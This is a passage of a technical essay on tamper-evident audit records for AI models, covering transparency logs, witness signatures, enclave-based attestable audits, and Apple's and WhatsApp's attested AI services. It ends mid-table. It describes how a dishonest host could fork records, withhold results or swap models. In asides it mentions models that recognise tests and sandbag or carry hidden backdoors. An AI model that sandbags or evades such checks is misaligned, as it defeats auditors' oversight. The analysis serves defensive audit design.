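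This resembles FAUST, where monitors also act first and check afterwards, but the receipt adds a deadline. Suppose B has a receipt from noon on Monday for its flag. Every head signed after noon on Tuesday must cover the flag. If one doesn't, B can publish the receipt, the head and the list of entries behind it. Anyone can then recompute the root from the list and see that the flag is missing. If the host won't release the entries, B can still present its receipt and show that the host cannot produce the matching proof.

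The delay also affects A, because the host may have received objections that it hasn't yet added to the log. If A wants to approve wider deployment on Friday afternoon, the monitors could set noon on Thursday as the deadline for objections. A would then read the version of the log covered by a head signed after noon on Friday. That version must include every objection with a receipt from before the deadline.

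But the host can refuse to issue a receipt, sometimes for a good reason. In the mailing-list thread *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues*, the operator DigiCert reported that it had stopped accepting certificates into an overloaded log to avoid missing the merge deadline. It expected that adding enough servers could take about 12 days. A similar outage in an audit would keep B's flag out of the record for as long, so B would need to send the flag directly to the other monitors or submit it to a second log.

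Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures of CT logs between 2016 and 2025. In five, the log missed its merge deadline, and in six it never included certificates for which it had issued receipts. Ayer, who runs a service that watches CT logs, recommends that a log issue a receipt only after it has signed and stored a head that covers the entry. This would be easy to do for an audit record with a few entries a day, and it would eliminate the merge delay.

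### Contradictory heads as evidence

If the host signs two heads with the same number of entries but different roots, the heads contradict each other. Anyone with the host's public key can verify both signatures without trusting whoever presents them.

Two heads for different numbers of entries may look compatible, so the evidence must also include the entries behind the larger one. A third party checks that these entries produce the root in the larger head, then computes the root of the first entries, up to the number the smaller head covers. If that root differs from the one in the smaller head, the host has signed two incompatible histories, because nobody can find two different lists with the same root.

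This happened in November 2020 to a log run by the Chinese certificate company TrustAsia. Ayer (2020) posted two of the log's signed heads to a public mailing list in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, one for 228,935 entries and one for 455,962. The log could not produce a consistency proof between them, and the entries it had given Ayer's monitor hashed to a different root from the one in the smaller head. Google's Chrome team confirmed the contradiction the next day. Another participant, Kurt Roeckx, found from his own collection of heads that the log had passed 228,935 entries two weeks before it signed the faulty head.

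TrustAsia traced the fault to a test system cloned from the real one. A configuration error connected the two, and some new data ended up in the test database. Chrome withdrew its approval from both affected logs, although nobody suggested bad faith. A dishonest host could deliberately fork a record in a similar way, by copying the server and continuing from an old state.

A similar mix-up occurred in 2016, when the Spanish authority Izenpe used the same key to sign for a test log and its production log. The thread *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key* (2016) describes a certificate that had a valid receipt but was missing from the production log more than 24 hours later.

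The log Yeti 2022 failed in another way. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) explains that on 30 June 2021 the root his monitor computed from the first 65,569,149 entries did not match the one DigiCert had signed. He traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, then flipped each bit of that entry's hash in turn and found that changing a single bit gave the value in the log's tree. The likely cause was a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

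DigiCert could not repair the log without either finding a certificate that matched the damaged hash, which is infeasible, or signing a corrected root for a log size at which it had already signed a different root. Everyone could see the same mismatch between the log's entries and its heads, so DigiCert had not shown different histories to different people. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, announced the log's retirement for 21 July and stressed that there was no evidence of fault by DigiCert.

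Websites kept working because browsers require receipts from several logs. Under the Chrome and Apple rules of the time, a certificate needed two to five receipts, depending on its lifetime, from logs that were approved when they issued the receipts. At least one of those logs also had to be approved when the browser checked the certificate. Monitors could protect an audit record similarly by filing each entry in two logs run by different operators.

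Ayer notes that the designers meant these checks to catch malicious logs, but in practice the checks have exposed innocent mistakes. Contradictory heads therefore prove that something went wrong and whose key was involved, but not that the host intended to deceive. A contract between a host and its monitors should say what happens after an honest failure, or the host will have a strong incentive to dispute every report of one.

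### Gossip

The host can still show each audience a different series of heads, each consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, because the specification itself contains no remedy.

Monitors gossip by sending one another the heads they have received. If monitor A has a head for 50 entries and monitor B has all the entries up to 60, B computes the root of its first 50 and compares it with the root in A's head. If the roots differ, B raises an alarm. Unlike an alarm in FAUST, this one includes the host's signatures, so the other monitors can check it themselves.

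A match covers only the history up to the smaller head. Suppose A and C each have a head for 60 entries and compare it with B, who has a head for only 40. Both comparisons succeed, but A's and C's histories may have diverged after entry 40. To rule this out, B has to catch up and compare again with both, or A and C have to compare heads directly.

Twenty monitors could all post their heads to a mailing list or a public page that the host doesn't control, rather than compare them in 190 separate pairs. But like the earlier protocols, gossip reveals a fork only after it has happened.

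### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that signs a log head only if that head extends the last one the witness signed. Monitors reject heads without enough witness signatures, so a host that wants to fork the log must first obtain enough signatures for both versions. In 2016 Ewa Syta and colleagues presented CoSi, a protocol in which thousands of witnesses jointly produce one compact signature.

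The logs that Valsorda describes use separate signatures:

1. The host sends each witness a new head, with a consistency proof from the head that the witness last signed.
2. The witness checks the host's signature and the proof.
3. If both are valid, the witness signs the new head together with the current time, and stores the head in place of the old one.
4. Once the host has enough signatures, it publishes the head with all of them.

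In Valsorda's key directory, this adds less than a second. A witness stores one head per log and never has to read the entries, so organisations can afford to run witnesses for free.

Suppose the host has a witness sign a head for three entries, and the third entry is B's flag. To mislead A, the host needs a second head for three entries with A's approval in third place. An honest witness refuses to sign it because the root differs from the one it already signed for that length. Like SUNDR's monitors, a witness must remember its latest head, and a witness restored from an old backup could sign both heads.

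Witnesses cannot detect that the host left the flag out of the log for everybody, but B can, and can alert the others.

The host can also give A an old head from before the flag, with genuine witness signatures. Valsorda's software originally allowed this, and he later recommended checking the times in the witness signatures. His directory publishes a freshly signed head at least once a day even if nothing has changed, so a monitor could reject any head signed more than a day ago.

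### How many witnesses must sign

Let there be n witnesses, of whom f are dishonest, and let monitors require t signatures on a head. Suppose the host obtains t signatures on each of two conflicting heads. That makes 2t signatures from only n witnesses, so at least 2t − n witnesses must have signed both heads. An honest witness never does so. The host therefore cannot produce two accepted heads if

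2t − n > f.

The log also needs t witnesses online and willing to sign in order to continue. If all f dishonest witnesses refuse, the n − f honest ones must be enough, so t can be at most n − f. Together the two conditions give 2(n − f) > n + f, or n > 3f. The monitors therefore need at least 3f + 1 witnesses to meet both conditions when f are dishonest.

With ten witnesses, the choice of t has these effects:

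| Signatures required (t) | Witnesses who must have signed both heads (2t − n) | Dishonest witnesses that cannot cause a fork | Witnesses that can refuse or be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | Up to 1 | Up to 4 |
| 7 | 4 | Up to 3 | Up to 3 |
| 9 | 8 | Up to 7 | Up to 1 |

Requiring seven witnesses balances protection against dishonesty with keeping the log running. Requiring nine protects against far more dishonesty, but the log would then stop if two witnesses had network trouble. For an audit, a stalled record is usually less harmful than a forked one, as long as B can email an urgent flag to the other monitors.

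If one group of readers requires t₁ signatures and another requires t₂, the condition becomes t₁ + t₂ − n > f. Valsorda warns that if ordinary users accept 3 signatures out of 10, monitors must regularly see heads with at least 8. Since 3 + 8 − 10 = 1, at least one witness would then have to sign both versions of a forked log. This works only if that witness is honest. To allow for two dishonest witnesses, monitors would need all 10 signatures.

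Valsorda's demonstration directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses: Google, the privacy company Mullvad and his firm, Geomys. Here 2t − n is only 1, so the rule does not withstand a single dishonest witness. Geomys also runs the directory, so if it turned dishonest, it could combine its own signature with Google's on one head and with Mullvad's on another. Monitors could prevent this by requiring all three signatures. In an AI audit, monitors should not count signatures from a witness run by the host.

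### Witnesses and full consensus

Witnesses can do without a full consensus protocol, in which members must agree on one result even if the proposer sends them different proposals. Suppose a head needs seven of ten signatures, and the host sends one head to five witnesses and a conflicting head to the other five. If the witnesses are honest, neither head can get seven signatures, and the log is stuck. Members of a consensus protocol would have to choose one of the two, which takes further rounds of messages and some assumption about network delay. Witnesses can leave the log stuck, because an honest host never sends conflicting heads. Parakeet, a 2023 system for publishing the encryption keys of messaging users, avoids full consensus for the same reason.

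Alternatively, the monitors could keep the record themselves, with each storing a full copy and all of them using a consensus protocol to agree on every new entry. On a network with no reliable limit on message delays, this also takes at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f dishonest ones, so A, B and C would need a fourth monitor to tolerate even one dishonest member.

The main advantage is that the host could no longer keep B's flag out, because B could submit it through any honest member. Blockchains work on this principle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) counts censorship resistance among the distinctive features of blockchains, but notes that they do not by themselves keep data confidential. The members also have to run servers around the clock, which small evaluators may find hard to sustain. If more than f members fail, the record stops.

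The monitors would have less work if the host ran the log and they acted as its witnesses. If A, B and C all had to sign each head, the host couldn't fork the log even if two of them colluded with it, but the log would stop whenever one was offline. The host could still refuse entries. I expect this would be enough for a small group that meets regularly, but a larger group with reason to fear censorship should keep the record itself.

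### Witness networks in 2026

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes two generations of public witnesses. The first, OmniWitness, followed several logs, including those for the programming language Go and the software-signing project Sigstore. Its volunteers struggled to keep software and lists of logs up to date. The second, ArmoredWitness, consists of 15 small dedicated devices that custodians around the world keep running. TrustFabric, a team at Google, operates the network, so Transparency.dev counts all 15 as a single "reputational unit". They should also count as one witness in the threshold rule, because a fault or a dishonest order at TrustFabric could affect them all.

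Much of the newer infrastructure was still in preparation in 2026. In April, Google listed one witness for development, which it said nobody should rely on, and one for staging, the last stage of testing before regular service. Its production witness was not yet ready. IPng, a network operator, wrote in *Certificate Transparency* in June that it had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second and was still building its production witness. Geomys warned in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its witness was fairly likely to encounter bugs and that outages would not page its staff. Evaluators who wanted to depend on witnesses would probably have to run their own or pay for a guaranteed service.

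### Signed models and logged digests

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose using public logs for AI models that people download. Their proposal builds on Sigstore, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation. A publisher creates a signing key for one-time use, so it has no long-term key to lose. The publisher then proves to Sigstore that it controls a particular online account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the key to the account. The publisher signs the model, and a public log named Rekor records the signature.

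Someone who downloads the model can then check that they received the same version as everyone else, rather than one prepared for them. The publisher can watch the log for signatures it never made. Meiklejohn and colleagues justify these checks by citing real attacks, including models that impersonated those of well-known organisations and more than a hundred instances of malware on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

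They released their signing software as an open-source library, and Sigstore reports that NVIDIA adopted model signing for its NGC catalogue in July 2025. Adoption elsewhere may be slow. Hugging Face already offered an older form of signing, in which publishers manage their own keys, but fewer than 2% of its models used it.

Rekor's protection against forks is also still developing. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced the log's second version, with built-in witnessing to follow "soon". By July 2026, Sigstore had decided to keep the first version as the default for the foreseeable future, with the second available as an option. This was partly to spare users two disruptive changes, because a move to quantum-resistant cryptography is also coming.

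A log entry identifies a model but doesn't show that the model is safe. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that CT never guaranteed that a logged certificate was "good", only that its owner could discover a bad one. A publisher can sign and log a model with a hidden backdoor, and every proof will be valid. Allen and colleagues similarly note that cryptography can establish that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that the report is accurate. For auditors, a logged digest is useful mainly because it shows that two test reports refer to the same declared version.

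Audit findings may also be too sensitive to publish, for instance if a flag describes how to get dangerous help from the model. Valsorda's directory puts only hashes of the keys in the log and stores the keys separately. Monitors could likewise log only hashes of their reports. They would add a random value to each report before hashing it, so that outsiders could not guess a short text such as "no serious findings" and confirm it by hashing. Monitors would have to keep the originals safe, because outsiders could not tell a lost report from one the monitor refused to reveal.

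With a hosted model, the log contains only the digest the host declared. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes extending the evidence to individual answers. The provider signs a series of statements about the training data, the weights, any quantized copy and the deployment, each containing the hash of the previous statement. It then signs every answer together with hashes of the prompt and the deployed weights.

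Sharif submitted the proposal to the IETF as an Internet-Draft in March 2026, with an expiry date of 2 October. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and publication does not imply IETF approval. SCITT, a broader IETF framework for logging signed statements about software, has a working group, but Meiklejohn and colleagues reported in 2025 that the framework was at an early stage and not yet suitable for production.

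In Sharif's draft, the provider publishes its keys at its own web address. The draft does not require a public log or witnesses for these keys, so a dishonest provider could give different monitors different keys. The provider could also run a cheaper model and sign its answers with the declared model's digest. The draft includes a field for a hardware-generated statement about the deployment, but the signatures rule out this substitution only if the hardware controls the signing key and signs only answers from the declared weights.

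## Attestable Audits: evaluations inside protected hardware

A provider that holds its own signing key can sign the digest of one model and run another. Some processors make this harder with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area where a program runs in encrypted memory. The machine's owner and its operating system are not supposed to be able to read or change anything inside. A program running there is called an enclave, and the processor can sign a statement identifying the program, called an attestation.

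Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran safety benchmarks on a language model inside protected hardware and had it sign the results.

### How attestation works

Brandenburger and colleagues describe the procedure for Intel's SGX, an early TEE:

1. When the host loads a program, the processor hashes its code and initial data. This hash is the measurement.
2. A monitor sends the program a challenge that contains a fresh random number.
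3. The program produces a report with the measurement, the random number and any data of its own.
4. A special enclave on the same machine checks the report and signs it with a key that belongs to the hardware.
5. The monitor checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The random number stops the host from replaying an old attestation. For the last comparison, the monitor must know what the measurement should be. It needs the program's source code and exact build instructions to inspect the code, build the program itself and compute the same hash.

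A program can use its own part of the report to identify files it has loaded, such as a model's weights, and to include a public key it has just created. Anyone who encrypts a file with that key knows that only the attested program can read the file, even though the host delivers it.

SGX protected at most 128 megabytes of memory when Brandenburger and colleagues used it in 2017, far too little for a language model. Newer systems, such as AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect a whole virtual machine. Their measurements also cover firmware, so a monitor can reject a version with a known weakness.

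### From a secret test to a signed answer

Schnabl and colleagues set six goals for their design:

| Goal | What it requires | How the design aims to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation identifies the weights and code | The enclave hashes the model it has loaded |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the tests | The enclave hashes the tests too |
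| Confidentiality | The auditor cannot see the weights, and the provider cannot see the tests | Each side encrypts its files for the enclave |
| Transparency | Outsiders can check which software and files produced the result | Digests, software and build scripts are public |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session remains for the next | Each session starts in a new enclave with empty memory |
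| Output verifiability | A user can tell that an answer came from the audited model | Every answer comes with an attestation |

The threat model includes an attacker who can intercept, alter or forge network messages. It also includes one who controls the machine and can copy its memory, restore an earlier state or try to infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The threat model excludes denial of service, so the host can still refuse to take part.

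To begin an audit, an enclave creates a new key pair and publishes an attestation covering the public key. The provider and the auditor each check this attestation. The provider then encrypts the model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test program and questions. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the tests in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code in the model or the tests from interfering with the rest of the enclave's program. Finally, the enclave publishes one overall result to a public log, with an attestation linking it to the digests of the model and the tests, and then shuts down.

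Users query the model through a second enclave, which downloads the audit's attestations and includes them in its own attestations. The provider loads the model again, and the enclave stops if the model's digest differs from that of the audited model. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, prompt, answer and audit result. If the answer is harmful, the user can show this statement to a regulator as evidence of a gap in the audit.

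In the text of *Attestable Audits*, the signature covers the result, but in the pseudocode for the audit step it covers only the digests of the model and the tests. The pseudocode needs correcting before anyone builds this, because it would let a host publish a better score than the audit produced next to a genuine signature.

Because language models answer partly at random, a host might also want to repeat a test until the model scores well. It cannot do so alone, because the auditor encrypted the questions for one enclave that no longer exists. But the host relays the enclave's messages, so it can withhold a bad result. The auditor would know a result was missing, but not what it was.

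### The prototype and its cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with its weights quantized to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles), and ToxicChat (prompts meant to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same quantized model on ordinary processors without protection, and an unquantized version on a graphics processor (GPU).

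| | Enclave, 4 cores | Unprotected, 4 cores | Unprotected, 8 cores | Unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

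In "Attestable Audits", inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper puts the ratio at 21.7, but according to its own table, that figure is for an unprotected processor with four cores.

Most of the difference came from running without a GPU. On four cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the unprotected model, though it cost twice as much per hour because it needed a larger machine. At 1.84 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, and ten million would take two months. This speed may be acceptable for a short set of handwritten questions, but not for long tests in which a model works through a simulated cyberattack.

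Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they did not test any. They also noted in 2025 that this protection did not extend across several GPUs, which the largest models need.

The provider can instead prepare a smaller version for the audit. An enclave loads the full model, quantizes it and signs a statement with both digests, so everybody can confirm that the quantized model came from the full one. The statement doesn't show that the two models behave alike. In a separate comparison, 4-bit and 8-bit versions gave similar results. The 4-bit version got 56.2% of its valid MMLU answers right and gave 12 toxic replies out of 500, compared with 57.5% and 11 for the 8-bit version. But such averages reveal little about rare dangerous behaviour. If B finds a fault in the quantized model, B's flag should include both that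 model's digest and the full model's.

### What several auditors gain

In the running example, C could record only the digest that the host declared. With Attestable Audits, the hardware computes the digest from the weights used to answer the questions. A and B can run their own tests in separate enclaves, at different times, and their results will carry the same digest if they tested the same model.

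The two auditors can work without seeing the weights or each other's questions, and without waiting for each other. The host can't read the questions, so it has less opportunity to train the model on them.

The signed results provide no evidence about answers that reach the public without an attestation. A host could run the audited model in an enclave for evaluators and a cheaper one on ordinary servers for everyone else. Monitors therefore need the public service to provide attestations too, as Apple and WhatsApp do for some AI features.

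The public service may also use different filters or a different system prompt from the audit. For example, one of the prototype's benchmarks told the model to act as a professional summarizer. Monitors should therefore compare the measured software as well as the model's digest. A model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly or behave well, which would make the score misleading even though the attestation was correct.

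### Restarting and cloning an enclave

Schnabl and colleagues send results to a public log, but an enclave could also keep the shared record. Its program could block every approval while a flag is open, and the host could not change that rule. This use is again only an illustration, because the designs below come from cloud services and model training on users' phones.

An enclave's memory is lost when the enclave stops. To preserve its state across a restart, the enclave can seal it, i.e. encrypt it with a key that only the same program on the same chip can obtain, and give it to the host to store. The host can't read or alter the sealed state, but it can keep several successive versions.

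Suppose the enclave seals its state after A's report and again after B's flag. The host can shut the enclave down, restart it from the older state and let A read a record without the flag. The host can also run two copies at once, one for A and one for B. Attestation doesn't reveal either trick, because every copy runs the correct program on genuine hardware.

A hardware counter could reveal the old state. When Brandenburger and colleagues measured Intel's counter, each step took about 60 milliseconds, which limited a simulated service to 12 operations per second. This would be fast enough for an audit record, but Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, note that SGX's built-in counter is now deprecated. A separate counter chip is risky because the enclave can't verify that the chip is in the same machine, so the host could connect the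 enclave to a chip elsewhere that the host controls.

### To save or not to save

Takagi and Hasegawa study federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model without sending their raw data. Each phone sends a model update, and the system adds random noise to the sum of the updates so that nobody can work out one person's contribution. In the method they use, the noise in each round depends on the noise in earlier rounds, so the program must keep its state between rounds.

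If the enclave seals this state, the host can clone it and run the same round twice with the same noise z. In one copy, the host combines a target's update x with zeros from phones it controls. In the other, it uses only zeros. Subtracting one result from the other reveals the update:

(x + z) − z = x.

If the enclave doesn't seal its state, there is no old copy to restore, but any crash destroys the state and training has to start again. The honest phones also can't detect a false crash, so the host can announce one and secretly continue the old run with phones it controls, which reveals more about the earlier updates.

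The same choice applies to an audit record. If its state isn't saved, B's flag would be lost in a power cut, which the host could cause on purpose. Saving the state prevents that loss but lets the host restore a version from before the flag.

### Randomly chosen auditors

Takagi and Hasegawa save the state but require clients to approve every use of it. At the end of each round, the enclave signs evidence that contains the hash of the previous round's evidence and names the clients who will check the next round. The enclave picks these clients at random from a list of available clients supplied by the host.

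For the next round, the host starts a new enclave from the saved state and gives it the chain of evidence. The named clients receive an attestation with the latest digest of that chain and a random number. Each client signs the random number only after checking the program and confirming that the client hasn't already approved a round for the same digest. The enclave releases its result only after receiving enough signatures.

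If the host clones the enclave, both copies need approval from the same clients for the same digest. If n clients are chosen and t must sign, the attack works only if at least 2t − n of them sign twice, as with witnesses. Because the clients are drawn at random, the host is unlikely to control that many.

Takagi and Hasegawa calculated how many auditors are needed for 10 million clients and 10,000 rounds. If the host controls 10% of the clients and another 10% of those available fail to respond, 129 auditors per round are enough to keep the probability of a successful fork during the whole run to at most one in 100 million. The probability that missing auditors halt the run is also at most one in 100 million. Each auditor receives about 5 kilobytes and sends back 64 bytes.

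More auditors are needed if few clients are online, because the host decides who is on the list. If only half the clients are online, the host's 10% could make up a fifth of the candidates.

Random selection suits millions of phones much better than a handful of evaluators. If five of twenty monitors side with the host, and the enclave draws seven monitors and requires five signatures, the host can fork the record whenever at least three of the seven are on its side. This happens in about 21% of draws. Asking all twenty and requiring thirteen signatures would rule out a fork, because at least six monitors would have to sign both versions and only five side with the host. The fifteen honest monitors could also continue if the other five refused to sign, as long as no more than two of the fifteen were offline.

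### Lightweight Collective Memory: the monitors remember

In Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), a protocol by Brandenburger and colleagues, the clients keep track of the latest state. The enclave holds the record and carries out and numbers every operation, and the clients don't recompute anything. Each client keeps only the number and hash-chain value from its own last operation, and the number of the latest operation that it knows a majority of clients have seen.

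A sends its number and chain value with each request. The enclave compares them with the values it has stored for A. If they match, the enclave carries out the operation, extends the chain and saves its state with the host. Otherwise it stops.

Suppose A's report is operation 2 and B's flag is operation 3, and the host restarts the enclave from the state saved between them. A's next request passes the check, because A's last operation was number 2. But when B returns with number 3 and the matching chain value, the restored enclave has no record of B's operation 3 and stops. To avoid this, the host has to keep B on a separate copy of the enclave.

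Brandenburger and colleagues claim that LCM guarantees fork-linearizability, but the published protocol appears to fall slightly short, for the same reason as in the first impossibility proof. The host can clone the enclave and deliver B's flag to one copy, which confirms it. A reads from the other copy and finds no flag. The host then delivers B's original request to this second copy, which accepts it because the copy still has B's old number. A's next read returns the flag. B's later requests will match only the first copy, so the host can deliver just one entry late this way, much as under FAUST.

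If the host separates a client from the majority, that client's operations stop becoming stable. This hints at a fork, but A and B still need their own channel to be certain of one. As with Venus, a majority is not enough for a sign-off, so monitors should change the program to report when everyone has seen an operation.

In tests with a simple database, an enclave that used LCM and handled requests in batches ran at 72 to 98% of the speed of the same enclave without LCM. LCM added 45 bytes to each request and 46 to each reply. It can move to another machine without losing track of the latest state. However, the prototype used preset keys and left out remote attestation.

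LCM assumes that all clients trust one another. They share one communication key, so a monitor that sided with the host could forge requests from the others. An administrator creates this key and the storage key, which protects the saved state, and could therefore help the host invent a history. For an audit, each monitor would need its own signing key, and the enclave should generate the storage key itself.

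### Nimble: other machines remember

*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) assigns this task to a replicated service. Several machines with protected hardware keep track of an application's latest state. After a restart, the application checks with them before accepting what the host has stored. Its users don't have to remember anything, so even a monitor who has just joined is protected.

Takagi and Hasegawa explain that Nimble withstands rollback because a recovering machine relies on agreement among the machines still running, not only on its own sealed state. If most of the machines crash at once, the group can't recover securely, so the dilemma remains for large disasters. Placing the machines at several institutions would make such a crash less likely, and a host that didn't control them couldn't cause one by turning off its own servers.

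Nimble's trusted program also has about 2,300 lines of code, excluding libraries, compared with 700 for the client-auditing system. A smaller program is easier to check, and Takagi and Hasegawa verified theirs with an automated prover. Their proof doesn't cover attacks on the hardware.

*A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) combines rollback detection with leases that control when an enclave may start, to prevent the host from running extra copies. But an honest host may need to roll back to an older state to restore a damaged record. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) presents Rebound, which allows rollbacks authorised by a policy and blocks the rest. For an audit record, the policy could require every monitor's signature.

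### Trust in the chip and the building

All these designs fail if the host can break into the hardware. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that defeat the protection in recent Intel, AMD and Nvidia products. A host that used such an attack could obtain valid attestations for the audited model while running a different model.

Intel said in its October announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the latest research did not change its position that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD took the same view and planned no firmware updates, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, and Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticises all three companies for not making the exclusion prominent. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure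 Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against.

The exclusion of physical attacks matters for AI audits because a large provider may own the servers and control who enters the building. Schnabl and colleagues count physical attackers among their adversaries and rely on encrypted memory to stop them, but the chip makers don't promise that it will stop them. Protected hardware is still useful against intruders who break in over the network and against honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. Against a determined host, monitors would also need control over physical access, such as by placing the machines in a data centre run by somebody else.

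Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each step on hardware from different manufacturers. Monitors could then choose which attestation to trust, and a host would have to break every type of hardware to deceive a monitor that required all the attestations. But breaking any one type would expose the weights and the tests. Monitors who trust none of the manufacturers have to rely on checks that need no special hardware.

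In the prototype, Amazon supplied both the protected hardware and the data centre, so an auditor who doubted the model's provider would have had to trust Amazon for both.

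## Apple and WhatsApp: public records of deployed AI software

*Attestable Audits* was a prototype, but Apple and Meta already run public AI services on a similar principle. In both services, the user's device sends data to a server only if the software named in the server's attestation also appears in a public record. The companies built these records to keep users' data private, even from company staff. Neither record has a place for evaluators' findings, so applying them to audits is again an illustration.

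### One request to Apple's servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple introduced it in 2024 on servers, or nodes, that use its own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a request roughly as follows:

1. The device prepares the prompt, the choice of model and the settings.
2. A load balancer, which spreads work among the nodes, sends the device a list of nodes that are probably free.
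3. The device checks each node's certificate and its attestation, which contains the measurements of the node's software.
4. The device compares these measurements with the releases in a public log.
5. It encrypts the request so that only the nodes that match can read it.
6. A node answers the request and then deletes it.

The load balancer can't decrypt the request or identify its sender. A relay run by another company hides the device's IP address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. An attacker who took over one node therefore couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to that node.

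### What outsiders can inspect

The log contains the measurements of all code that runs on the nodes. Apple also promises to publish every production software image, including the operating system, applications and other executables. It may take up to 90 days to do so after logging a release, so a build could run for three months before any outsider can examine it.

Researchers can study these images on an ordinary Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, its tools let them check the log's consistency, download the files for each release, start a release in a simulated node, and modify the software to look for flaws. Apple has also released the source code of several components and offers rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for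 Public Security Inspection*.

The production models are harder to check. Apple's nodes protect model files against tampering in the same way as code. But in its 2024 announcement, Apple promised to log and publish its software and did not specify whether the log also covers the model weights. Researchers run demonstration models in the simulated node. A monitor could use these materials to study how Apple handles a prompt, but not to establish which model answered it.

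Before the launch, the security firm Trail of Bits pointed out a more basic limit. Its *PCC* (2024) argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees here because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A dishonest Apple could certify a machine that reports false measurements. To address this, Apple has several teams cross-check each server before it enters service while an outside observer watches. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) also contains a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young on its examination of the provisioning system's controls from May 2025 to April 2026. These checks give some assurance about Apple's procedures, but a user's device cannot repeat them.

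On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes nodes with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Titan security chip. A second append-only ledger lists all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker who broke one manufacturer's protection would still have to break the other's. Apple alone still approves the software. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

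### WhatsApp and the log at Cloudflare

Meta's Private Processing lets people on WhatsApp use an AI model to summarise unread messages or suggest how to write new ones. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes a newer use, private conversations with the AI. The servers use AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so unlike Apple on its original nodes, Meta doesn't make the hardware that signs the attestations.

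According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated March and October 2026), the app first obtains an anonymous credential and connects through a relay run by the network company Fastly. It then sends a fresh random number to a server chosen by a load balancer that does not know who the user is. The server returns an attestation with that number, digests of its software, and signatures over those digests by Cloudflare, another network company. The app has Cloudflare's public key and AMD's root key built in. It sends the messages only if all the signatures are valid and no digest has expired or is on a revocation list. The server makes similar checks before it passes the messages to the servers that run the models.

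Cloudflare, which maintains the log, is a separate company from Meta, but the two built the system together. Before Meta puts a new component into service, it must send Cloudflare the component's digest and receive a signature over the digest, the time and a running number called the epoch. The signature confirms that Cloudflare has logged the component, not that it has inspected it.

Meta calls the record of WhatsApp's AI software "a simple log maintained by a third party" and states that it isn't based on a Merkle tree. An app has only Cloudflare's signature as evidence that an item is in the log, and it cannot get a proof that the item is in the same list that researchers see. Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* describes a verifiable append-only log similar to Certificate Transparency, but that log is for the public keys of messaging users.

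WhatsApp's log covers more than Apple has promised to log:

| Item | Digest in the log | Can eligible researchers inspect the item? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and serving software | Yes | Yes |
| List of revoked items | Yes | Yes |
| Identities of authorised machines | Yes | Yes |
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| System prompts | Yes | No |

Meta therefore cannot replace the weights or the system prompt without adding a digest to the log. A monitor who follows the log would see when something changed, but not how the model's behaviour changed.

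### Two commissioned reviews

Meta hired two security firms to examine the system before launch. Six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with access to the source code and the running machines. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, reported 28 findings:

| Outcome after Meta's fixes | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity | Informational |
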